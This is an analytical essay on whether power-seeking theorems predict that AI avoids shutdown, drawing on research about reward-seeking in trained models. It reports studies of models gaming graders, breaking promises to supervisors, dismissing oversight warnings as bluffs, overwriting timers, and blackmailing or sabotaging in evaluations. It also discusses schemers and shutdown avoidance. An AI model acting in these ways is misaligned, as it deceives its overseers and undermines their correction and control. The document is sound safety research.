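The count becomes an ordinary probability for an observer who believes that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Swapping states leaves these beliefs unchanged, so their orbit has only one member, and whatever holds for "most" of the orbit holds for the beliefs. In the two-room example, this observer can conclude that going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

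The conclusion also follows from a weaker assumption. The proof pairs every reward function that favours going left with a partner that favours going right, and it is enough for the observer to think each partner is at least as likely as the original. The conclusion can fail if designers are much more likely to choose the originals.

Suppose a robot can end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and always settles in the state with the highest reward. If the highest reward is equally likely to be on any of the ten, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/10. If designers are instead c times as likely to put the highest reward on shutdown as on any particular other state, the probability becomes c/(c + 9), which is 50% when c is 9 and 90% when c is 81. A large majority of rearrangements can therefore outweigh a moderate bias in how people choose goals, but not a strong one. The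 environment is the same in all three cases, so we would have to study designers and training to find out how strong the bias is.

### Dividing up the possibilities

The usual justification for equal weights is the principle of indifference, which assigns all outcomes the same probability when you have no reason to think one more likely than another. This works well for dice, but Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, point out that it does so because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Even for dice, the principle gives the wrong answer if we count orientations in space instead of faces, because a die almost never comes to rest on a corner. And if we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of one half.

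*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, meaning a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? It depends on how we pick the chord:

- **Random endpoints.** Put one end at a corner of the triangle. The chord is longer than a side if the other end lands on the third of the circle between the two opposite corners, so the probability is 1/3.
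- **Random point on a radius.** Draw the chord through this point, at right angles to the radius. It is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- **Random midpoint.** Pick any point inside the circle as the middle of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if the point is inside a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

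All three methods treat some set of possibilities evenly, so the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. The post argues that questions about a "random" AI goal likewise have no answer until we know something about the process that produces it.

The robot with ten end states has this problem too. With an independent random reward for each state, shutdown is best for one in ten reward functions. Suppose the robot can choose any of 90 positions for its arm before it switches off, and the modeller records the position as part of the state. There are now 90 shutdown states and nine others, so shutdown is best for 90 in 99 reward functions, or about 91%. If the modeller instead records only whether the robot is on or off, shutdown is best for one in two, even though the robot and its off switch are the same in every case.

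Thorstad's Dreamland shows how an engineer could build this change of description into an AI. If each state in Dreamland were a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, an engineer who trusted the equal-weight count would conclude that giving an AI enough different ways to count sheep makes it safe.

### Counting features instead of states

The obvious reply is that some descriptions are more natural than others. Hardly anyone would give a robot 90 separate rewards for where its arm stopped. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* conceded that there may be no single correct way to describe the space of possible goals, but argued that some ways are more principled than others.

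Most rearrangements of a reward function are also far too complicated for anyone to have written down. If an environment has 1,000 states, each with a different reward, specifying which state gets which reward typically takes about 8,500 bits, or roughly a thousand characters of text. With a million states, it takes over two million characters. A reward such as "one point for each parcel delivered" takes only one line to write. Designers usually base rewards on a few things they can measure, so the rewards of different states are not independent.

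Turner's way of building this into the theory is to rearrange features instead of states. Suppose the reward for a state is a weighted sum,

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

where fᵢ(s) is the amount of feature i in state s, such as the number of parcels delivered, and wᵢ is the reward for each unit of it. An orbit now contains only the rearrangements of the n weights.

Suppose the robot's nine other end states each correspond to a different finished task. There is one feature for each task and a tenth for being off. As long as the arm's position isn't a feature, all 90 shutdown states have the same features, so they get the same reward. If the ten weights are all different, shutdown is best in a tenth of their rearrangements, whether the modeller lists one shutdown state or 90.

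This fits the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version of the indifference principle, which Belrose and Pope discuss but don't accept. Huemer would apply the principle only to the variables that explain the others. The weights explain the rewards of individual states, so it makes more sense to apply the principle to the weights than to the rewards. But the designers' aims explain the weights, so on Huemer's view we shouldn't apply it to the weights either.

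The choice of features still affects the result. If the only features are "on" and "off", shutdown is best in half of the rearrangements. Some sets of features also lack the symmetry that the theorems need. For example, suppose a robot's reward depends only on how much iron and coal it ends up with. If it switches off, it has neither. If it stays on, it must end up with one unit of iron or one unit of coal, and it can choose which.

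With weights of 2 for iron and −1 for coal, the robot does best to stay on and collect iron. If we swap the weights, it does best to stay on and collect coal, so every member of this orbit favours staying on. With weights of −1 and −2, it does best to switch off whichever way round we assign them, so every member of this second orbit favours shutdown. Counting within orbits can't settle which orbit is more likely. That depends on whether the designers would reward the robot for collecting materials or penalise it. Someone who builds a mining robot would presumably reward it, so we have good reason to expect staying on to be optimal, but that reason comes from knowing what mining robots are for.

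### Whether the agent could easily have had other goals

Thorstad's other objection applies even if everyone agrees on the states. He calls rearrangements "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. In his example, an agent in the two-room environment shuts itself down because it assigns 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of L1 and L2, 1 to each of R1 and R2, and 0 to the start and the doorways.

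If only long-run average reward counts, shutdown is the sole best choice in about 19% of the rearrangements of these values and ties for best in another 9%. Staying on is better in the remaining 72%. For instance, if we swap the values of shutdown and R2, the agent goes into the right-hand room.

Thorstad suggests that the most natural reason the rearrangements might matter for predicting what agents will do is that an agent that doesn't avoid shutdown was lucky. It could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements if its designers had built or trained it slightly differently, so if they train many such agents, many will avoid shutdown. The 2021 model leaves out training, so it can't be used to check whether this is true.

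Thorstad illustrates the doubt with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Someone with those values swapped would think robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Some people may have had such values, but Thorstad finds it implausible that he could easily have been one of them. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Helping is now the best option in only a quarter of the ways to assign the four values to the four acts. With 99 crimes on the list, it would be best in only one in a hundred, even though listing more crimes doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one.

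This is a good objection to using the count alone. But the example is persuasive because we already know a lot about how people come to have their values, and ordinary upbringings rarely produce people who think that helping old ladies is terrible. We know much less about how training affects an AI's goals. Thorstad argues that even with training data and a capacity for moral learning that were far from perfect, a superintelligent agent would conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent could understand that people would prefer it to shut itself down and still not care. The objection removes one reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't show that they would accept it.

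### Counting goals in trained networks

Similar arguments are common in AI safety, and Belrose and Pope wrote their essay against one about "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training in order to pursue other aims later. As the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set it out in a report, the argument is that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme and still score well in training, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well. So, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, in which there are "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training would avoid it.

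Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function can get all 992 right and give any of the 19,999 possible answers to each of the other problems. Almost none of these functions get even half of the other problems right, so if training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems. But such networks learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

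Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, though ordinary training doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new examples. Some had weights close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

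The experiments show that giving equal weight to every function a network could learn can be very wrong. They don't measure the probability of any particular goal, and the 2021 theorems count reward functions, not networks. Still, given these results, anyone who uses equal weights to forecast what training produces needs to justify them. Some later work on the goals that networks learn counts only the reward functions that fit an agent's training, but equal weights within that smaller set still need justification.

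Several replies defend counting but count something different. In the comments on the essay, one reader points out that many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function, and that simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones. If we count settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalise, as they do. AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth also argued that a corrected version of the argument about goals survives.

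Another commenter asked what the counting adds once simplicity determines the probabilities. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6. A defender of counting replied that you multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities, and that most goals differ from human values under every weighting that seems reasonable. That may be right, but the conclusion now depends largely on the weighting, which the defender didn't calculate for any actual training method.

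A similar exchange followed *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. A commenter argued that, of all the weight settings of an enormous network that would produce a superintelligence, only a vanishing fraction would produce a friendly one. The post's author granted that this was a more reasonable starting point than some others, but replied with an analogy. Of all the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishing fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet it isn't that hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs, and we don't know how hard it is to set up one that reliably produces AIs that don't kill us.

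The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, and suggests that Belrose and Pope may disagree. But the further a count is from how developers train systems, the weaker the evidence it provides. It seems right to judge the orbit counts this way. An orbit gives a goal that a company might actually use the same weight as each of the many scrambled versions that nobody would think to write down, so its majorities are weak evidence about the goals that real systems will have.

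## Whether trained networks pursue their reward functions

Even if we know exactly which reward function a developer used, step 3 of the inference requires the trained network to pursue it. The network's learned goal is whatever outcomes its internal processing favours, and these may differ from the outcomes that earned reward.

### What reward does in an update

*Learned* and *rewarded* come apart in the arithmetic of training. For a language model, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) sets out, the state is the question plus the part of the answer written so far, and each action adds a token, meaning a word or part of one. A function R(x, y) gives the reward for answer y to question x. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples an answer and then changes the weights as follows:

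θ_new = θ + η × R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the weights, π(y | x) is the probability the network gave to the answer, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The learning rate η is a small number that keeps each step short, and the reward appears only as a multiplier.

Suppose the robot from the earlier example has a single weight θ and makes one choice at Desk. It goes to Workshop with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise switches off. Workshop is worth 2 and Off is worth 1. The weight starts at 0, so each choice has a probability of 50%, and η is 0.1. One update runs like this:

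1. The robot happens to choose Workshop and the training program records a reward of 2.
2. The program computes how fast the log-probability of that choice rises with θ, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
3. It adds 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the weight.
4. The probability of choosing Workshop next time is now 52.5%.

If the robot had switched off instead, the same rule would have lowered the weight by 0.05 and made switching off slightly more likely. Workshop wins in the long run because its updates are larger. (Developers often subtract an average reward first, so that a below-average result makes an action less likely.)

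After the update, the robot contains the number 0.1 and no record of the reward. A reward of 1 with a learning rate of 0.2 would have produced the same robot. If training continues until the robot chooses Workshop 99% of the time, and the developers then swap the two rewards, the optimal policy immediately becomes switching off. The robot keeps choosing Workshop until further updates change its weight.

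A robot with one weight is too simple to represent reward. A large network could come to represent it if computations that used such a representation tended to produce highly rewarded outputs, but the update rule does not guarantee that it will.

Developers of language models also tend not to maximise reward alone. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the network as it was before reinforcement learning. So even a network that maximised this objective would generally not be an optimal policy for the reward function.

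### Turner's argument

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued from the way these updates work that networks trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He also argued that a reward function shouldn't be read as a statement of how good different outcomes are. He limited the argument mainly to policy-gradient methods in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of its environment.

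Turner used a strict test for what he called a reward optimiser. It must reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button, which delivers the reward, whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The argument has three premises:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. Early in training, those computations are about the task, such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". The robot isn't yet thinking about reward, so the updates don't strengthen thoughts about reward.
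3. By the time the robot understands the button, its decisions already revolve around trash. Pressing the button itself would train it to press buttons, and it would then collect less trash. So it has a reason to leave the button alone.

The first premise roughly matches the mathematics, but the gradient changes any weights that can make the action more likely, including ones that played little part in producing it. Turner later revised the essay because the original described reward as only strengthening existing computations.

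Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce networks that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. He also pointed out that evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals that pursue this above all else.

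The third premise relies on instrumental convergence, since the robot avoids the button to protect its present goal. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who remarked that an AI might want to control the button for the same reason, to stop anyone from using it to change its values. Turner's argument therefore weakens the case for predicting a system's goals from its training rewards, but a system with other goals could still seek power.

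### Planning and knowledge of the grader

Some systems do use reward when they choose actions. A planning agent can use an explicit model of reward to predict how much each plan would produce, then pick the one with the highest prediction. Critics of the essay said that reward is such an agent's target in any ordinary sense, and that Turner had set aside the kind of system that matters most, because capable agents plan. Turner accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would pursue reward, but doubted that any real training method approaches it.

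The critics are right about planners of this kind, but their point only partly supports step 3. A planner with a learned reward model pursues the reward that model predicts. In situations unlike those in its training, the predicted reward may be very different from the reward its developers would have given.

Another objection concerns systems that understand how people score them. Such a system can do the task as intended, or it can do whatever will score highest. Both strategies earn the same reward when the scoring is perfect, but the second earns more when it has flaws, so training should favour the second. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, add that trying to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, works for almost any reward function. A model can use this strategy across many tasks,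 whereas a habit of grabbing trash helps only in tasks that involve trash.

Turner's second premise also fits language models badly. Before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on a great deal of text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. If a model already represents reward, updates can strengthen that representation. Turner conceded this in 2025 and said he considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022.

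Turner maintained his main claim that reward is not the optimization target. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he argued that most of what people call reward hacking is specification gaming, in which a model meets the stated criterion in an unintended way, such as by writing the expected test results directly into its code. He predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tries to influence the reward signal.

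As support, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment that trained a model on increasingly exploitable tasks and then gave it access to its own reward function. The model altered the function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. A commenter on Turner's follow-up offered the counterexample of a model that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer to return zero. Overwriting the timer tampers with a measurement, but it is also an unintended way of following the instruction, so the action alone doesn't show which the model was trying to do.

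### Evidence from recent language models

Several experiments in 2026 looked for reward inside models or in the reasons for their choices. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model's answer would be correct. Less than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough for a useful prediction, even before the model had written anything.

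Xu and colleagues then switched off the most predictive 1% of neurons in one layer of a model. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, while switching off a random 1% made little difference. Its scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe this causal evidence as preliminary. Even if it holds up, it shows only that the model tracks how likely it is to succeed, which would be useful for deciding when to try another approach. The reward in these experiments was 1 for a correct answer, so they can't distinguish pursuing reward from pursuing correct answers.

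OpenAI's model o3 provides more direct evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. As training went on, the model's written reasoning referred more often to reward and oversight that weren't part of the scenario, and the model more often searched its environment for a grader. In one test, this happened even though the reasoning did not get longer.

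But talking about reward didn't always change what the model did. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers about its own power-seeking, it increasingly discussed what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether beliefs about reward cause a model's choices. They trained two copies of a checkpoint, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The grader and users had to disagree because a model trying to please users might otherwise assume that they like whatever the grader rewards. Both copies were then given the same programming tasks.

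Averaged over 14 programming tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader from early to late checkpoints. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, showed much smaller changes. The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then can't finish its task without the tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

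| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue reward in some sense, because only the implanted beliefs differed between the two copies. It comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. But a similar pattern appeared in a second honesty test. The method also gave larger effects for two models whose training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had led them to cheat on programming tests. On simple tasks, one of them shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

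Other researchers intervened on the models' internal activity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports that awareness of graders increases during training, is lower in deployment and doesn't always appear in the model's written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a similar intervention that made a model more willing to give a better answer for a lower score. Strengthening the representation made the model think more about cheating but not cheat more, so reward-seeking doesn't simply rise and fall with the strength of the representation.

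None of this settles why a model would pursue a high score. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tested the o3 checkpoints with a prompt in which a direct instruction conflicts with a hint about reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, often dismissing the warning as a bluff. Some readers concluded that the late checkpoint just seeks reward on the current task. One of the researchers replied, "we can't tell what it is", because a system that seeks reward to protect some other goal could behave the same way.

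Predictions about shutdown depend on why a system gets high scores. A system whose only goal is a high score on the current task has no reason to avoid being switched off once the score is final, but a system that gets high scores so that its developers won't change its goals does.

The o3 results count against Turner's 2022 expectation that reward would be at most a minor motive. They don't meet his later test, because the model followed the grader's supposed preferences without tampering with the reward signal. They also don't establish step 3 in the form the theorems need. Both copies of the late checkpoint had the same history of rewards, yet one broke its promise about ten times as often as the other. To predict this difference, we need to know what each copy believed about its grader, and we can't learn that from the reward function used in training.

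### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

Before writing the essay, Turner had defended studying optimal policies in an online exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Turner argued that perfect agents are a sensible place to start, much as a physicist might start with a simplified model and add realistic details later. Ngo replied that this simplification changed what was being studied. He compared an optimal policy for a small environment to a cheat sheet with the right answer for every state, which is very different from being skilled at a task.

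Ngo also argued that the goals networks learn may be distributed quite differently from reward functions. Gradient descent might easily produce networks that follow rules and rarely produce ones that plan for outcomes. Training on almost any reward function would then produce a network that doesn't tend to seek power, even if the optimal policy for that function does. Turner agreed that this was important but still thought the theorems were useful for reasoning about very capable systems.

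His view changed after the 2022 essay. He wrote that the 2021 paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target, and that the 2022 paper with Tadepalli makes it to a lesser degree. He added disclaimers to the first paper and edited the second. In May 2023, he attached a note to his original post about the theorems, calling the post practically irrelevant to alignment. He later added to his exchange with Ngo that he had been very wrong to disagree about optimal policies, which he called "a serious error" that had made his work much less impactful.

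None of this affects the proofs. Turner withdrew one interpretation of them and offered another in the same addition, where he wrote that the theorems still have interesting implications for internal utility functions that a system uses in planning. On this reading, the numbers that the theorems rearrange are scores inside the network, and the developer's reward function matters only because it influences those scores.

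For the theorems to apply in this way, a network would need to do several things:

- It has to predict the outcomes of the actions it could take, and being switched off has to be one of the outcomes it distinguishes.
- It has to score predicted outcomes consistently, so that the same outcome doesn't become attractive or unattractive depending on how someone words the request.
- It has to choose actions because their predicted outcomes score well, and look far enough ahead for shutdown to affect the result.

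The earlier count of four in six would apply to the internal scores of a robot that met these conditions. It would not apply to a robot that ran on separate habits, such as "when trash is in view, grab it", because that robot would have no such scores to rearrange.

One advantage of this reading over the original is that researchers could in principle identify the correct states by examining which outcomes a network distinguishes. Splitting the Off state in two changed the earlier count, and the theorems didn't determine which description was correct. Under this reading, the symmetry conditions would have to hold in the network's model of the world, including its mistakes. For example, a network might have no reason to protect its off switch if its model didn't include what the switch does.

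This reading still does not establish which scores training tends to produce, and weighting internal scores equally is no easier to justify than weighting reward functions equally.

The o3 experiments suggest that some models meet some of the listed conditions. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues say they hand-picked, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership objects to broken commitments, predicted that the grader's tests would fail if it honestly gave up, and decided to make the promise and break it. The model chose between predicted outcomes, but both were results on the current task. Applying the theorems to shutdown would also require evidence that the model scores what happens to it after the task.

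## How objectives are actually chosen: designed rewards and human data

Any scores a network uses internally come from its training, which developers don't choose at random. They pretrain language models on human text, reward answers that a second network predicts people will prefer, write specifications of how a model should behave, and automatically score tasks such as programming and mathematics. Each of these makes some goals far more likely than others, so weighting all the goals in an orbit equally doesn't describe current practice. But the favoured goals could be safer or more dangerous than goals drawn at random.

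### What good intentions establish

Turner and colleagues granted that designers usually aim for good reward functions, but replied that harmless ones may still be hard to specify. The theorems don't show this, because they count reward functions without measuring how hard each one is to write. For example, "one point for being off" is easy to write, and it makes shutdown optimal wherever the agent can switch off at once. A reward function that gets useful work done without encouraging harmful power-seeking is harder to write, but an orbit count doesn't separate useful reward functions from useless ones.

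Thorstad calls the underlying problem "designer neutrality": the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the systems. We want to know what will probably happen given the choices those people make. From a neutral model, we can conclude at most that they should use some judgment. Thorstad expects anyone who thinks good reward functions are too hard to find to argue for that claim.

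He makes the same objection to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, in which the agent strips resources from a region to which it gives no weight. The designers presumably set the weight on each region, and they could give a large weight to the region where people live. The agent would then prefer to move resources into that region from elsewhere.

Thorstad is right that the theorems leave this out, but adding facts about designers doesn't always make the forecast more reassuring. If designers are c times as likely to put the highest reward on shutdown as on any particular other state, the robot with ten end states settles on shutdown with probability c/(c + 9). For an ordinary task reward, c is probably below 1, because customers rarely pay for a robot whose best option is to be off. If c is 1/2, the probability of shutdown is about 5%, compared with 10% under equal weights. If designers never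 put the highest reward on shutdown, it is zero. Goals that designers select can therefore favor avoiding shutdown more often than random goals do, although designers who deliberately reward a robot for accepting shutdown make shutdown more likely.

### Human text

During pretraining, nobody specifies a goal. The network learns to continue text and picks up regularities in what people write, including norms. A random rearrangement of rewards is as likely to put the highest value on robbing an old lady as on helping her, but human writing favors helping her.

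Language models learn these norms well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate 37 behaviours were in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. They collected about 40 ratings for each combination and asked models to predict the average. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than any participant's own ratings, and GPT-5 beat 97.8% of participants. The comparison favours the models a little, since participants gave their own opinions rather than predicting the average. The models also made systematic mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 out of 9 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4.

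Thorstad argues that this kind of moral understanding makes badly specified goals less dangerous than they used to be. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do that. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Post-training starts from a network that already has this knowledge, so developers don't have to write human values into a formula from scratch.

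But a model can represent a norm without consistently acting on it. Research reviewed in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained moral categories nobody had trained for, but also that models changed their moral justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. Models' views about norms can also be harsher than people's. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), several models favored more punishment and intervention when someone breaks a norm, while people preferred restraint.

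Human text also contains ambition, self-preservation and a great many stories about AI systems that turn on their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text matters by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and changing only what the training text contained about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. They designed the misaligned action to be useful for many goals, for example because it avoided shutdown or gained resources. The extra documents described AIs in situations like those in some of the questions, so Tice and colleagues kept a second set of questions that no extra document covered. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

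| Pretraining text | Questions the extra documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so 45% doesn't show a strong preference for power. But ordinary text about AI did push the model towards the power-seeking option, and adding text about well-behaved AIs, only about 1% of the training text, pushed it much further the other way. After all four models had the same post-training, and with a prompt asking for good conduct, the model trained on ordinary text chose the power-seeking option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added text.

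After post-training, the model trained on extra misaligned documents did better than the ordinary one, so bad text does not always produce worse models. The models were also small and answered multiple-choice questions, which is quite different from choosing actions in the world. Still, the experiment is direct evidence on step 2, because it measures how often training produces a preference for the power-seeking option and what changes that rate.

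### Preference models

The second network, which predicts people's judgments, is called a preference model or reward model, and developers usually train it on comparisons between answers. When its scores serve as the reward, training favors answers that look helpful and decent to the people comparing them. This is much better than selecting answers at random, but it also favors answers that look good only because those people missed their flaws.

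Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match what the designer wants. In an early example they cite, people rewarded a system for grasping a ball with a simulated claw, and it learned to position the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Ngo and colleagues expect the problem to grow as systems produce work that is harder to check. For instance, a system rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn the most by illegally manipulating prices.

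A reward model also has biases that nobody chose, because it starts as a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love". On average, 2.3 of the top ten answers from the Llama group were achievement words, compared with none from the Gemma group.

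The difference remained when Christian and colleagues trained reward models themselves, using the same preference data for both. A high score for the word "freedom" is very different from a drive to acquire power, and one-word answers are an odd test. But the study shows that two companies could collect identical human judgments, follow the same procedure and still reward different things.

### Written specifications

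Some developers also write down how a model should behave and train the model on that text. Anthropic calls the text for its Claude models a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is used in training. Before post-training, Anthropic trains the network on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it. It then trains the network on example conversations that another Claude model has rewritten to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and reinforcement learning comes after that.

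This deliberately selects for safer goals. Kutasov and colleagues measured its effect with fictional scenarios in which blackmail, sabotage or framing someone would help the model achieve its goal or, in some cases, avoid shutdown. Constitution documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Training on example conversations also worked, but only if the examples were good. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which a model declined a similar opportunity to misbehave reduced the rate only to 15%. Choosing the examples by preference-model score worked even less well, apparently because the scores were unreliable in these situations. When the examples also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

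The most efficient data consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical problem and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well as about 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

The same work weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, which came from a chat. Kutasov and colleagues traced much of the original blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats. That training was enough for models used mainly for chat, but a model with tools and a task of its own tended to revert to the behaviour it had learned in pretraining to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. Giving the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude made misbehaviour more common.

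According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence because Anthropic trained it on scenarios built to resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also trained on such scenarios, blackmailed at a rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also found new kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A specification can make safe goals much more likely, but its effect depends on how well the training data teaches the model to follow it in new situations.

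### Automatic scoring

When a program checks the model's answer, the reward might be 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. This reward function is very unlike one that assigns rewards at random, because it rewards one result and ignores nearly everything else.

Under such a reward, if an agent can pass the tests by continuing and would earn nothing if switched off first, every optimal policy avoids early shutdown. The orbit argument would show only that staying on is optimal for most of the reward functions it considers, whereas for this one it is certain. But the incentive ends once the score is final, so it lasts long only if the tasks are long or the network learns a goal that extends beyond them.

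Tests can also reward the wrong behaviour, as hand-written rewards did long before language models. In one example that Thorstad cites, an agent lost reward for every tomato it could see that needed water, so it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such errors may arise, but wants an argument that they would become severe enough to lead to human disempowerment. The bucket example doesn't provide that argument, since the agent hardly gains power by blinding itself. A misspecified reward can depart from what the designer wanted in any direction. Turner and colleagues' reply that harmless rewards are hard to specify therefore needs evidence that the errors tend to favour power-seeking, not just examples of misspecified rewards.

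### How far narrow training spreads

Some of the best evidence on the direction of errors comes from fine-tuning, training a finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. In the original experiment, by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even to advocate eradicating humanity. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as teaching material, so the insecure code alone didn't cause the change.

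Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured this effect, called emergent misalignment, in eight open models. They fine-tuned each one on 13 sets of examples and tested it for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. Their measure is the rise in a behaviour as a share of the room it had to rise:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

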